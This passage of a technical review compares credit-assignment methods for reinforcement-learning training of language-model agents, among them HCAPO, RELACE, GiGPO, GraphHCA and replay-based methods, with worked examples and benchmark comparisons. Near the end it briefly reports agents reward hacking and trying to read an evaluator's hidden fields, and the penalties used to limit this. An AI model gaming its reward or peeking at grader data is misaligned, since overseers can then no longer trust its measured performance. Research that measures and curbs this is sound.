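After this comparison, the token's weight of 1.2 is no longer measured against the backup's 0.8, because the two choices belong to different states. If every success from a state has the same weight, dividing by the standard deviation cancels that weight, so the weights matter only where they differ between actions in the same state. For the token, that difference is in the right direction, since a lucky success without a request should get a lower weight than a success with one. For the backup, accurate weights favour neither choice.

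Both methods also apply the ratio only to the action taken, whereas the original theorem averages over every episode that passes through the state. With exact ratios from the original token task, the average for requesting the token is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 instead of 0.8, and the average for going without it is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 instead of 0.2. The extra weighting exaggerates real differences between actions but doesn't change the average when the ratio is 1.

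The correction makes little difference in a small group, as the four episodes from the start of the report show. GRPO gave the backup a total of +2 and the token +1. With exact hindsight ratios and no discount or smoothing, RELACE gives the backup about +3.2 and the token +1.9. The local comparison still depends on which episodes happened to succeed, and the RELACE score still includes the GRPO score.

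As with COCOA, the weights have no effect when the reward is zero, so the hindsight score of a useful token request does not protect it in a run that fails through bad luck.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi call the weights a measure of retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution, and they warn that the theory behind hindsight credit doesn't make their estimator unbiased. Zhang recommends labelling such estimates as proxies unless researchers have calibrated them by restoring earlier states.

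### The mask on successful episodes

Both methods apply what Tan and colleagues call a "do-no-harm" mask. If an episode succeeded and a step's correction is negative, the mask sets the correction to zero. The credit for any action in a successful episode is therefore

GRPO score + max(0, correction)

and can never fall below the GRPO score. A backup in a successful episode keeps all the credit that GRPO gave it, however irrelevant it looks in hindsight. In the group of four, that is at least +1 in each of the two successes.

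The mask does protect useful actions that the model has misjudged. Suppose seven of eight episodes succeed, and HCAPO again gives the token a weight of 0.8. The GRPO score is +0.38 and the correction is −0.23, so the token's total score is 0.15 without the mask and 0.38 with it. But the backup, with a weight of 1.12, has a total score of about 1.12, which is about three times as high.

Under the mask, a habit can still become less likely if the alternative is reinforced. Suppose that a backup delays an otherwise identical success by one step, and that the same state occurs in four successful episodes, two with a backup and two without. RELACE's discount makes the return after a backup 0.6 times the return after skipping it. Before the mask, the corrections are −0.87 for the backup and +0.87 for skipping. The mask deletes the negative correction, and the agent still learns to skip the backup,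 but half as fast.

More generally, if the agent makes the backup in a share p of these visits, the mask leaves a share p of the correction. The mask therefore removes 90% of the correction for a habit that occurs in 10% of visits, but only 10% for one that occurs in 90%. If the agent always makes the backup, there is nothing to compare it with and the correction is zero. In this example all the pressure against the habit comes from the discount, because the hindsight ratio is 1 either way.

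### Whether a prompted score is a hindsight probability

Everything above assumes that the hindsight scores are accurate. In the original method, a classifier learns them from the agent's actions in past episodes. A prompted language model instead estimates how well each command fits the outcome, and its scores depend on how the prompt is worded.

RELACE's prompt replaces the task description with an instruction to reach the exact final observation. If that observation lists copied files, the spurious contributions that COCOA removes reappear. Suppose the agent makes backups only half the time, so the action's original score is 0.50, and suppose its hindsight score is 0.95. The ratio of hindsight to original score is then 1.9, compared with 2 for the token request, and clipping gives both actions a weight of 1.2.

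Removing the task description can also leave the model without evidence that a step was useful. In one of the paper's example tasks, the agent must cool a potato and put it on a table. If the final observation mentions only a potato on a table, nothing in the model's input indicates that the potato had to be cooled.

RELACE's training logs suggest that the prompt itself has a large effect on the scores. For actions the agent took, true hindsight probabilities are on average at least as high as the original ones (strictly, in average logarithm), because knowing the outcome can only make past actions easier to guess. In a WebShop run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the hindsight score was instead lower, averaging 0.28 over the first 50 training steps and 0.69 over the last 50 of 200, compared with 0.92 for the original score in both periods. Dividing by the episode's mean removes a drop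 shared by all steps in the episode, but not one that affects some commands more than others.

In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores of this general kind track success. They studied written reasoning instead of agents, and their prompts contained a critique or a correct answer instead of a final state. They show that the ratio of an action's probability given success to its probability given failure ranks actions by their value, but only if both probabilities come from one consistent model of what happens. Probabilities obtained by putting two different pieces of text in a prompt may not meet that condition.

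Their score compared the model's probabilities under a helpful explanation with those under a misleading one. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. A separate judge model with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs did contain the information needed. A simpler score, closer to RELACE's, fell on average for both correct and incorrect solutions when the model saw the helpful explanation.

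Adding the two-sided scores to an outcome reward made training worse. Five ways of doing so reached between 24.2% and 33.9%, while the outcome reward alone reached 64.2%. Several of these variants bounded the scores, but they still did worse than the outcome reward alone. On biology questions with the correct answer in the prompt, a one-sided score distinguished right from wrong solutions in 81% to 92% of pairwise comparisons, and accuracy rose by 27 to 28 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a score tracks success before training on it. Agent tasks with a concrete final state may be closer to the biology case, but neither HCAPO nor RELACE includes such a check.

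### The ALFWorld and WebShop benchmarks

The main evidence for both methods comes from two text-based environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores such as moving, examining, cleaning, heating or cooling objects. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), which introduced a related method called GraphGPO, reports 3,827 tasks in six categories. An episode ends when the agent succeeds or has taken 50 steps.

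In WebShop, the agent gets a shopping request and must search, choose options and buy a matching product. *AdaStep* (2026) reports a catalogue of 1.18 million products. In one of RELACE's examples, the request is for a heather-grey tuxedo T-shirt in youth size medium for under $30, and the agent buys it in six steps. Partial matches earn partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100, but an episode counts as a success only if the product meets every requirement. Episodes are usually limited to 15 steps.

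HCAPO and RELACE both use Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. In HCAPO's setup, the agent receives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, and loses 0.1 for each invalid command. The prompt contains only the two most recent steps and the current observation.

These benchmarks are useful for comparing overall performance, but none of their actions are labeled as acquisitions or habits. A higher success rate could come from better credit assignment to the steps that matter, from faster learning or from shorter runs.

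### Results and borrowed baselines

The table gives success rates in percent. The third column shows which paper the figures come from, because neither HCAPO nor RELACE reruns the older methods in its main comparison.

| Method | Model size | Source | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.5B | GiGPO paper | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| GiGPO | 1.5B | GiGPO paper | 86.7 | 65.0 |
| HCAPO | 1.5B | HCAPO paper | 87.0 | 68.5 |
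| GRPO | 7B | GiGPO paper | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 7B | GiGPO paper | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 7B | HCAPO paper | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| GRPO | 1.5B | GraphGPO paper | 77.86 | 71.35 |
| GiGPO | 1.5B | GraphGPO paper | 90.88 | 73.83 |
| GraphGPO | 1.5B | GraphGPO paper | 92.71 | 78.65 |
| RELACE | 1.5B | RELACE paper | 96.35 | 79.43 |
| GraphGPO | 7B | GraphGPO paper | 95.31 | 80.31 |
| RELACE | 7B | RELACE paper | 97.66 | 82.29 |

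HCAPO's results are averages of three seeds. Tan and colleagues copied the GRPO and GiGPO figures from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025). On ALFWorld with the larger model, HCAPO has a substantial lead of 13.8 points over GRPO. Its 0.6-point lead over GiGPO is small compared with its standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With smoothing, HCAPO reached 96.9% on the larger model but only 87.2% on the smaller one, so the benefit of smoothing is also uncertain.

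Tan and colleagues also tested HCAPO on questions that require a search engine. Across seven sets of questions, the larger model averaged 48.3% accuracy with HCAPO and 47.2% with GiGPO. They attribute the gain on simple questions to HCAPO giving more credit to the decisive query, but they report only accuracy, not how much credit each query received.

A one-point difference between methods means little, because later reproductions of the same baseline differ by much more. For GiGPO on ALFWorld with the larger model, *GAGPO* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.8%, while *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.8%, which is above HCAPO's 91.4%. With the smaller model, *RewardFlow* (2026) reproduced GiGPO at only 74.2% instead of the published 86.7%, despite using GiGPO's original training settings.

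RELACE's percentages are consistent with three runs of 128 validation tasks each. Its GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO figures come from *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, and its HCAPO figures come from Tan and colleagues. The two sources used different environments. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* added the agent's location and the objects it was holding to ALFWorld's observations, and used a version of WebShop with more text on each page. Both changes noticeably improved the older methods' results.

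The effect is large enough to reverse the ranking of HCAPO and GRPO. On WebShop with the smaller model, HCAPO's 68.5% is 11.7 points above GRPO in the HCAPO paper's table but 2.9 points below GRPO in RELACE's. RELACE's 10.9-point lead over HCAPO is therefore not reliable evidence that RELACE is better. Its lead over GraphGPO on the same benchmark is only 0.8 points, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 3.9.

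The better evidence for RELACE is its 3.6-point lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld with the smaller model, and its early learning. After 50 training steps with that model, RELACE completed 51.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 40.6% for GiGPO, and 39.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 23.7%. Some of the GiGPO curves come from a single run.

Both methods are cheap to add. The extra scoring took about 8% of training time in each paper.

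### Shorter episodes on WebShop

Tan and colleagues give more direct evidence that HCAPO removes useless actions. During training on WebShop, the average episode length settled at about 5.8 steps with HCAPO but stayed near 7.8 with GRPO. The share of "redundant" actions also fell.

However, they define an action as redundant if its hindsight score, without the softening, is 0.9 or less. In the four-action example, the token request is redundant, with a score of 0.60, but the backup is not, with a score of 0.95. The share of redundant actions can also fall because the model becomes more certain of its commands, even if the agent doesn't drop any of them. In RELACE's logs, the average hindsight score on WebShop rose from 0.24 at the start of training to 0.79 after 200 steps.

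The episodes do get shorter, but the hindsight scores may not be the cause. Unlike GRPO's score, HCAPO's correction discounts the reward. Finishing two steps sooner raises the discounted reward at each earlier step by 11%, whatever the hindsight scores are. Feng and colleagues describe a WebShop case in which discounting alone favours clicking the right product at once over clicking a wrong one first.

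A higher success rate also shortens the average episode, because unsuccessful searches can run until the environment stops them at 15 steps. If every additional success replaced a 15-step failure with a six-step purchase, this would account for 0.7 steps of the two-step reduction with the larger model and about 1.1 with the smaller one. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues warn against interpreting episode length on its own. Their method, GAGPO, also shortened episodes on both benchmarks without using hindsight scores.

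HCAPO may well have taught the agent to stop taking needless steps in the shop. The same training pressure would discourage making a backup if that takes an extra step. But it also discourages a slow acquisition, and it would not remove a habit that takes no extra step, such as adding a needless option to a command.

### What the ablations isolate

To test what HCAPO's correction contributes, Tan and colleagues multiplied the whole correction by a factor ω and trained the smaller model on ALFWorld. Success rose from 72.8% at ω = 0 to 79.7% at 0.2, 84.4% at 0.5 and 87.0% at 1. This steady rise is good evidence that the correction helps. But ω scales the discounted reward along with the hindsight weights, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them is responsible. The ω = 0 row also matches the copied GRPO results in every category, down to the standard deviations, so it is evidently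 not a new run.

The discount could matter a lot. When Zhu and colleagues turned it off in GAGPO by raising γ from 0.95 to 1, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 93.5% to 82.7%.

RELACE's ablation comes closer to the question of the denominator. It compares four versions on WebShop with the smaller model:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GiGPO, without hindsight weights | 73.83% |
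| Weights from the hindsight score alone | 75.78% |
| RELACE's ratio on the action but not on the actions it is compared with | 60.94% |
| RELACE in full | 79.43% |

Dividing by the original score gains 3.65 points over the hindsight score alone, as expected from the four-action example. But the table gives no spread, and 75.78% corresponds to 97 successes out of 128. If that was a single run, its sampling error alone is about 3.8 points, as large as the gain. The poor result in the third row makes sense because that version compares a weighted return with unweighted ones. The paper describes this result as a peak value and marks it with an unexplained asterisk.

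Like HCAPO's ablation, the comparison between GiGPO and RELACE doesn't isolate the contribution of the hindsight scores. RELACE also adds smoothing and the mask, and it uses a discount of 0.6 instead of GiGPO's 0.95. At 0.6, finishing one step sooner multiplies the return by 1.67, while two clipped weights can differ by a factor of at most 1.5, so the effect of finishing sooner can outweigh that of the hindsight scores. Neither paper reports a run with every weight set to 1 and the rest of the method unchanged, which would isolate the scores' contribution.

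## GraphHCA and related methods: estimating credit from pooled episodes

HCAPO and RELACE prompt a language model to estimate how likely an action was, given the outcome. Other methods estimate credit by counting what happened in the agent's own episodes. GRPO already runs several episodes of each task from the same starting point, and these often pass through the same state. For example, the agent may reach the same page of search results in two episodes and click on a different product in each. These methods can merge the episodes at that page and compare the two clicks without a critic, a hindsight classifier or an extra prompt.

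### GiGPO: comparing actions from a shared state

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), the method of Feng and colleagues, collects all the steps in a group of episodes that start from the same state. It computes the discounted return after each step and compares it with the others:

step credit = (return − mean return from that state) / standard deviation

It then adds this to the episode's GRPO score. In the WebShop case above, discounting ranks the agent's click on the right product above its earlier click on the wrong one. Another agent's click on "next page", which led to failure, gets the least credit.

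The mean return from a state estimates its value, so GiGPO has a separate baseline for each state. If the state records the token and an agent that has it makes a backup, GiGPO compares that agent only with others that have the token. The backup then gets no credit on average, even when it nearly always accompanies the token. But each return still includes luck in the outcome. On the four episodes from the start of the report, GiGPO gives the backup about +3.2 and the token +1.9, the same totals as RELACE.

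### GraphGPO: progress along a merged graph

GraphGPO, introduced in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, merges all the episodes in a group into one graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each action is an arrow to the next state. The method finds the length d of the shortest path from every state to success, even if the path combines parts of several episodes. An action that leads to state s′ gets the score

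ω^(d(s′) + 1)

times the reward for success, where ω is 0.1 on ALFWorld and 0.2 on WebShop. A state with no path to success counts as one step further away than the furthest state that has one. GraphGPO then standardises the scores of the actions taken from each state and adds the GRPO score.

A useful step in a failed episode can now get positive step credit if it leads to a state from which another episode succeeded. In early training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed episodes made progress, while 65% of those in successful episodes did not. A detour that returns to an earlier state forms a loop in the graph and scores lower than moving on. This would discourage a backup that takes an extra step, if the state after the backup counts as the same as the state before it.

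Shortest paths are unreliable because a single lucky success can create one. In the token task, agents without the token succeed 20% of the time. With groups of eight, about 56% of groups contain both a success with the token and one without it. In those groups, the states with and without the token are equally far from success, so requesting the token gets the same step score as going without it. Larger groups make this worse, because a lucky success is almost certain in a group of 64. *MileGPO* (2026) makes the general point that GraphGPO cannot distinguish states at the same distance.

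The GraphGPO paper also proves that its score for a given transition has no variance in a deterministic environment. The proof assumes a fixed graph, but in training each new group of episodes produces a different graph.

### GraphHCA: the hindsight ratio from the next state

GraphHCA, which Zhu and colleagues published in September 2026, replaces the shortest path with an average. Its derivation starts from the hindsight ratio for success:

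h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The method makes two assumptions. Transitions are deterministic, so an action taken in state s always leads to the same next state s′. The chance of success also depends only on the current state, not on how or when the agent got there. If Φ(s) is the chance of success from s, the ratio becomes

Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

No model of the hindsight distribution is needed, only one number for each state. GraphHCA estimates these numbers and turns them into credit as follows:

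1. It merges the group's episodes into a graph and records how often the agent took each action from each state.
2. It sets Φ to 1 at success and 0 at failure. For every other state, Φ is 0.95 times the average Φ of the next states, weighted by those frequencies. Repeating this calculation converges to a single solution, even if the graph has loops.
3. It raises any Φ below 0.01 to 0.01 and takes the logarithm. The raw credit for a step is log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s), the logarithm of the hindsight ratio.
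4. It standardises the credits of all steps from the same state and adds the GRPO score. A state that occurs only once gets no step credit.

The factor of 0.95 is there because merging states discards the length of each path. Without it, a detour would cost nothing.

With a pass-or-fail reward, Φ is the value function, as Zhu and colleagues note, and the hindsight form adds little to it. All actions from a state share the same Φ(s), so standardising removes the denominator of the ratio. This leaves a comparison of the next states by their estimated chance of success, which a critic also provides. The new part is estimating that chance from pooled episodes instead of training a network.

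The logarithm can distort credit when outcomes are random. Suppose four agents have the token, two of them make a backup before running the job, and one of the four jobs fails through bad luck. If the state ignores backups, making one leads back to the same state and has a raw credit of 0. The estimated Φ of that state is 0.70, so a successful run gets log(1/0.70) = +0.36 and the failed run gets log(0.01/0.70) = −4.24. Running the job averages −0.79, so GraphHCA gives more credit to making another backup. With plain differences in Φ, running the job would average +0.05 and get more credit than the backup. The problem doesn't arise if transitions are deterministic, but that assumption suits a simulator better than a live server that sometimes times out.

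### When the graph records the backup

In the original token task, making the backup and skipping it each take one step. Suppose the agent then runs the job as a separate last step. If the graph's states don't record the backup, both choices lead to the same next state, so they get the same step credit in every group. The random variation in the outcome is credited to the last step, where the agent has only one available action.

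If the graph does record the backup, the two choices lead to different states. In the group of four, both episodes with the token and a backup succeeded, and the one with the token but no backup failed. GraphHCA therefore estimates a high chance of success after a backup and no chance without one. The table gives the total credit in this group, including the GRPO score.

| Method | Token | Backup |
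|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1 | +2 |
| GiGPO | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| GraphHCA, states ignore the backup | +2.5 | +2 |
| GraphHCA, states record the backup | +2.5 | +3.2 |

GraphHCA ranks the token first only when the states leave out the backup. Even then, the backup keeps the +2 from its GRPO score. The token does better than under GiGPO because requesting it in the unlucky fourth episode gets positive step credit.

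Recording the backup doesn't bias its credit, since both branches succeed equally often in the long run. But episodes with and without a backup no longer reach the same nodes afterward, so each branch's success rate is estimated from fewer episodes. Meulemans and colleagues showed a similar result for states, where hindsight credit assignment reduces to REINFORCE if the state records every action.

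The effect grows quickly with the number of idle choices. Suppose eight agents each make three idle yes-or-no choices before they can request the token, and the state records all three. Each agent has a 39% chance of reaching the token choice in a state that no other agent shares, in which case the request gets no step credit. With ten idle choices, the chance is 99%.

### Experiments with GraphHCA

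Zhu and colleagues tested GraphHCA on ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and sees the board as an image. They trained Qwen2.5 models for 150 updates with groups of eight episodes, using three random seeds. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | Sokoban, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
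| GRPO | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 | 71.1 |
| GiGPO | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 | 79.0 |
| GraphGPO | 91.0 | 94.1 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 84.0 |

GraphHCA's clearest gain over GraphGPO is on ALFWorld with the smaller model, where it leads by 4.7 points with standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.0. The two methods are level on WebShop. The Sokoban result is less certain, because the GraphGPO paper reports 87.0% for GraphGPO on puzzles of the same size, above GraphHCA's 84.0%. The extra calculations take less than 0.1% of training time.

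The most informative ablation gradually replaces the average over next states with the best next state and changes nothing else. Success on ALFWorld falls from 95.7% with the average to 90.1% with the best next state, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%. This is good evidence for averaging, and it is consistent with the lucky-success problem in the token task.

Removing the GRPO score lowers success to 92.5%, so most of the performance comes from the step credit. Lowering the discount from 0.95 to 0.55 reduces success to 90.7%, partly because any state eight or more steps from success then falls below the 0.01 floor and is treated like a failure. No reported ablation replaces the log ratio with a plain difference in Φ to test whether the hindsight form contributes anything.

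### States that occur once or rarely

Singleton states, where only one step in the group starts, are common. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) found that they account for 30% to 36% of steps throughout training on ALFWorld, and that states shared by two or three steps account for another 25% to 30%. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) argues that exact matches hardly ever occur in large text environments. *BiPACE* (2026) adds that exact matching separates observations that differ only in wording.

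This especially affects new acquisitions. Suppose only one agent in eight finds the token. The other agents also passed through the state where that agent requested it, so the request gets step credit, but the estimated value of having the token comes from only one episode. In about one group in six, the agent with the token fails through bad luck while at least one agent without it succeeds, and the request then gets the lowest step score in its group.

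Large groups of matching steps aren't always informative either. Late in GiGPO's training on ALFWorld, most groups contained six to eight steps because all eight agents behaved alike. If all eight make a backup, comparing them gives no evidence about the effect of skipping it.

One remedy is to match pages more loosely. GraphGPO inserted random advertisements into WebShop pages and compared exact matching with a version that merged pages whose embeddings (numerical summaries of their text) were more than 95% similar. With the most advertisements, the success rate was 74.2% with exact matching and 78.3% with embeddings. With fewer advertisements, the gap was within the spread between seeds. But a similarity threshold ignores small differences even when they matter. A long page could be more than 95% similar to the same page with an added "access granted" line, so the two would be merged.

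### States that look alike

If matching ignores the token, it merges states that have the token with states that don't, so requesting the token appears to change nothing. The next table shows GraphHCA's raw credit, with unlimited data and no discount, for the earlier agent that makes a backup in 90% of episodes with the token and 10% without it.

| What the matched states record | Requesting the token | Making the backup |
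|---|---|---|
| Token only | +0.47 | 0 |
| Token and backup | +0.47 | 0 |
| Backup only | 0 | +0.39 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the backup gets credit for the token's effect. This could easily happen at a command line, where a list of files shows the copies but not the agent's permissions. More episodes would not correct the error, because it comes from the matching.

*Gated-BEPO* (2026) describes a similar failure on ALFWorld. An agent must put a mug in a cabinet, but the observation doesn't show whether it is holding the mug, so its visits to the cabinet before and after fetching the mug merge into one state. Since putting the mug away leads directly to success from the merged state, GraphGPO gives that action a score of 1 and fetching the mug at most 0.1, even though the task requires both. *Gated-BEPO* averages over outcomes and relies partly on the episode's result, which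 reduces the error but does not recover the missing information.

WebShop has the same problem. In an episode that Feng and colleagues print in full, the text of the product page doesn't show which colour and size the agent has selected. If states are matched using only this text, choosing a colour, choosing a size and buying are all treated as actions from the same state. With GiGPO's discount of 0.95, the returns for these three actions in a successful episode are 0.90, 0.95 and 1 times the reward. The step comparison therefore favours buying immediately, unless enough other agents buy without choosing the options and fail.

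Adding the missing details to the observations, as the GraphGPO paper did on ALFWorld, works when the designer knows which acquisitions matter. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) instead groups steps by both their current state and how much recent history they share, then combines the comparisons. Requiring more shared history reduces the bias from hidden differences but leaves fewer episodes to compare. It also separates episodes whose past actions differ in ways that don't matter to the task.

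### Hindsight Policy Optimization: comparing intents

Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO) works without deciding whether two states are the same. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small language model to map each state and action to a point in a space of intents, where differently worded requests for the same thing lie close together. They then compare the points from all episodes with those from successful ones.

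The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Calculating it also produces a score v for every point. This is the function that maximises

(average v over successful episodes) − (average v over all episodes)

while differing between any two points by no more than the distance between them. The standardised score becomes the step credit, which HPO combines with the GRPO score. Even a step that occurs only once gets a score, because nearby points must have similar scores. Jiang and colleagues prove that the variance of the score is at most a quarter of the squared diameter of the space. They acknowledge that the method introduces some bias in return.

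On seven sets of questions that require a search engine, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with HPO reached an average accuracy of 44.1%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO and 40.5% for PPO. A version that takes its successful episodes from a fixed set collected before training reached 43.9%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the fixed set reached 39.2%, compared with 37.5% for fresh successes and 34.7% for GRPO. These are averages of three seeds. Training the smaller model on the step credit alone worked only slightly worse than training it on the usual outcome reward, so the step credit does contain useful information.

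But HPO scores a step by how typical it is of success, and doesn't restrict the comparison to alternatives from the same state. For the agent with the 90/10 habit, suppose having the token and making the backup each move a point by a distance of 1, in perpendicular directions. The optimal score is then 1 higher with the token than without it, and 0.41 higher for making the backup than for skipping it. The backup gets this credit even though the points record whether the agent has the token. HPO requires nearby points to have similar scores, which lets it learn from rare steps but also spreads the token's credit to the habit that accompanies it.

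## Changing a step and observing the result

GraphHCA and similar methods can compare two actions only when several episodes happen to reach the same state. A more direct test is to return to a point in the middle of an episode, take a different action and see how the episode ends. This gives real outcomes for the alternative action, but it requires extra runs and an environment that can return to an earlier point. Less demanding methods change only the record of the episode or use a trained model to predict the effect of the change.

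### Fresh rollouts from an intermediate point

A rollout is a continuation that the policy generates from a given point to the end of the episode. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use rollouts in place of PPO's critic. From each intermediate state s, the model generates K continuations, and their average return estimates the state's value:

V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

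The credit for a step is then δ, as with a critic, but computed from these estimates. The resulting policy gradient is unbiased for any K, and a larger K reduces the noise. The default K is nine. The policy doesn't train on the extra continuations, which serve only to estimate values.

Suppose the agent in the token-and-backup task runs the job as a separate last step. With nine rollouts from each point, the token request gets an average credit of 0.3, with a standard error of 0.21. A backup made after the agent has the token gets an average credit of 0, with a standard error of 0.19. In about 15% of such episodes, the backup gets more credit than the token request.

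On mathematics problems, VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one. But each update was better, so VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger.

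Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether PPO's critic could identify the best next step. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and used 256 rollouts per state to find out which was best. For most of training, the critic picked the best step hardly more often than chance. They also found that most reasoning steps barely change the probability of a correct answer.

Restarting from an intermediate step is easy when a language model is solving a math problem, because the text so far is the whole state and can be fed back to the model. C3 (*Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment*, 2026) uses the same property for teams of language models. It freezes the transcript at one point, samples several alternative actions, runs each to the end and compares each result with the average of the others.

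Rollouts require more resources for an agent that acts through tools. Running nine rollouts from every point in a thirty-step episode adds about 4,200 steps, 140 times the length of the episode.

### Replays of household tasks

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) measured how reliable such comparisons are for an agent. The study used 172 decision points from 43 ALFWorld episodes. At each point, it ran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, and the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model finished every run. It then repeated everything with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 runs.

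The two sets of measured effects had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.33. In the second set, 3 of the 172 effects were distinguishable from zero. Rankings within a single episode were more consistent, though many pairs of steps tied. Even 80 runs per decision point are often too few for replay to distinguish a step with a small effect from one with none.

The study re-ran the original action as well as the alternatives, which is essential because the recorded outcome may be due to luck. Suppose an agent with the token makes a backup and fails through bad luck. If it restarts before the backup and skips it, it succeeds 80% of the time. Skipping the backup seems to help enormously compared with the recorded failure, but it makes no difference compared with fresh runs that include the backup, which also succeed 80% of the time.

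Replay can also test hindsight scores that take less compute. Haiyue Zhang adapted HCAPO's score and compared its ranking of the steps in each episode with the replayed effects. The median rank correlation was 0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08. For a 72-billion-parameter model acting as a judge, it was 0.11. The low correlation for HCAPO's score doesn't support the assumption that the score tracks an action's effect. It doesn't prove that the score is uninformative either, because the comparisons used only three runs per action and noise in the replays tends to lower the correlation.

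A training test compared hindsight scoring with the same scoring done without the outcome. This is close to an ablation that the HCAPO and RELACE papers do not include. The version with hindsight was 1.6 points ahead after three updates and 1.6 points behind after six. The test was too short to show which version is better, and only 7 of 96 groups in the hindsight run contained both high and low rewards to learn from.

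### CVT-RL: checking a sample of decisions

Since replaying every decision takes so much computation, one can replay a few and predict the results for the rest. Meng, Sun and colleagues do this in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) for an agent that answers questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking claims. They called the method CVT-RL in the first version, in June 2026, and PCCC-RL in the revised version. The reward is 1 only if the agent answers correctly and cites the complete set of supporting passages.

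At a chosen decision point, the method works as follows:

1. It restores the tools to their state just before the action.
2. It runs the agent's action in one branch and an alternative in the other.
3. The same frozen policy finishes both branches.
4. The difference D between the two final rewards is one noisy measurement of the action's contribution.

An action's contribution depends on the policy that finishes the branches and on which alternatives are available. The method replaces the action instead of deleting it, and the replacement must be a legal tool call at that point. If repeated proposals are illegal, the method uses giving up on the question as the replacement. A separate audit checks that the restored tools are in the right state and return the same next observation.

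The choice of alternative may depend on anything before the decision, but not on the action the agent took. Suppose that when the agent requested the token, the alternative was always another way of requesting it, and when the agent went without the token, the alternative was always another way of going without it. Neither comparison would show a difference, so the agent would never learn to request the token. The same rule applies to baselines. Meng and colleagues prove that if the alternative depends only on the earlier history, the average update is the true policy gradient.

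For decisions that it doesn't replay, the method relies on a predictor trained on earlier batches. If the predicted credit is d and the method replays the decision with probability q, the credit is

d, if it does not replay the decision
d + (D − d) / q, if it does

Dividing by q compensates for the decisions that went unchecked. In the RUDDER example, a backup received a false credit of 0.05. If the method replays one backup in four (q = 1/4) and both branches end the same way, the replayed backup's credit is 0.05 + 4 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.15. The three unchecked backups keep their credit of +0.05, so the average over all four is zero. RUDDER with immediate rewards had no such correction, so its error built up over training.

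However, the credit estimates are noisy. If the branches end differently by chance, the credit for that one backup jumps to +3.85 or −4.15. The method reduces this noise by using the same random draws in both branches where it can, and it allocates more replays to decisions where prediction errors would affect the update most.

Meng and colleagues first tested how accurately their method assigns credit, using a small artificial environment where they could compute every action's true contribution. Over 2,000 decision points, the average error was 0.116 with the predictor alone and 0.067 with replay. This is more direct evidence than most papers on credit assignment offer, although an average error doesn't show how the method treats actions with no effect.

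They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. Each method could generate up to 100 million tokens in training, including those from replays. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with complete evidence, averaged over eight seeds.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 29.5 |
| Same constraints, no replay | 51.8 | 31.0 |
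| Same replay access, no correction for sampling | 52.5 | 33.0 |
| C3 | 55.8 | 35.9 |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7 | 36.8 |

The fairest comparison is with the third row, where the baseline has the same access to replays but uses a fitted score as its credit. PCCC-RL leads that baseline by about four points on both sets. It leads C3 by only 0.9 points, and C3 did better on a looser measure that scores the answer alone. When two methods made a single update from identical replay records, the differences were too small to detect, so the benefit takes many updates to appear. For the same number of ordinary episodes, training with replay took about twice the computation of training without it. At the largest computing budget on MuSiQue, C3 and a version that replays decisions uniformly at random both did better than PCCC-RL.

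The first version of the paper reported that measured reward hacking, meaning reward earned by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. The revised version has new experiments, and its main results do not include this figure, so the drop shouldn't count as evidence for the current method. In the revised version's training, separate penalties, not the replayed credit, limit two related behaviours: making unsupported claims and trying to read the evaluator's hidden fields.

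### Editing a transcript or re-running the episode

Changing the text of a finished episode takes much less computation than running it again. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, hide parts of a model's written reasoning and measure how far the probability of its answer drops. Parts that cause a large drop get more weight in training. The model generates no new text after the edit, so the score measures how much its prediction of the answer relies on the hidden text.

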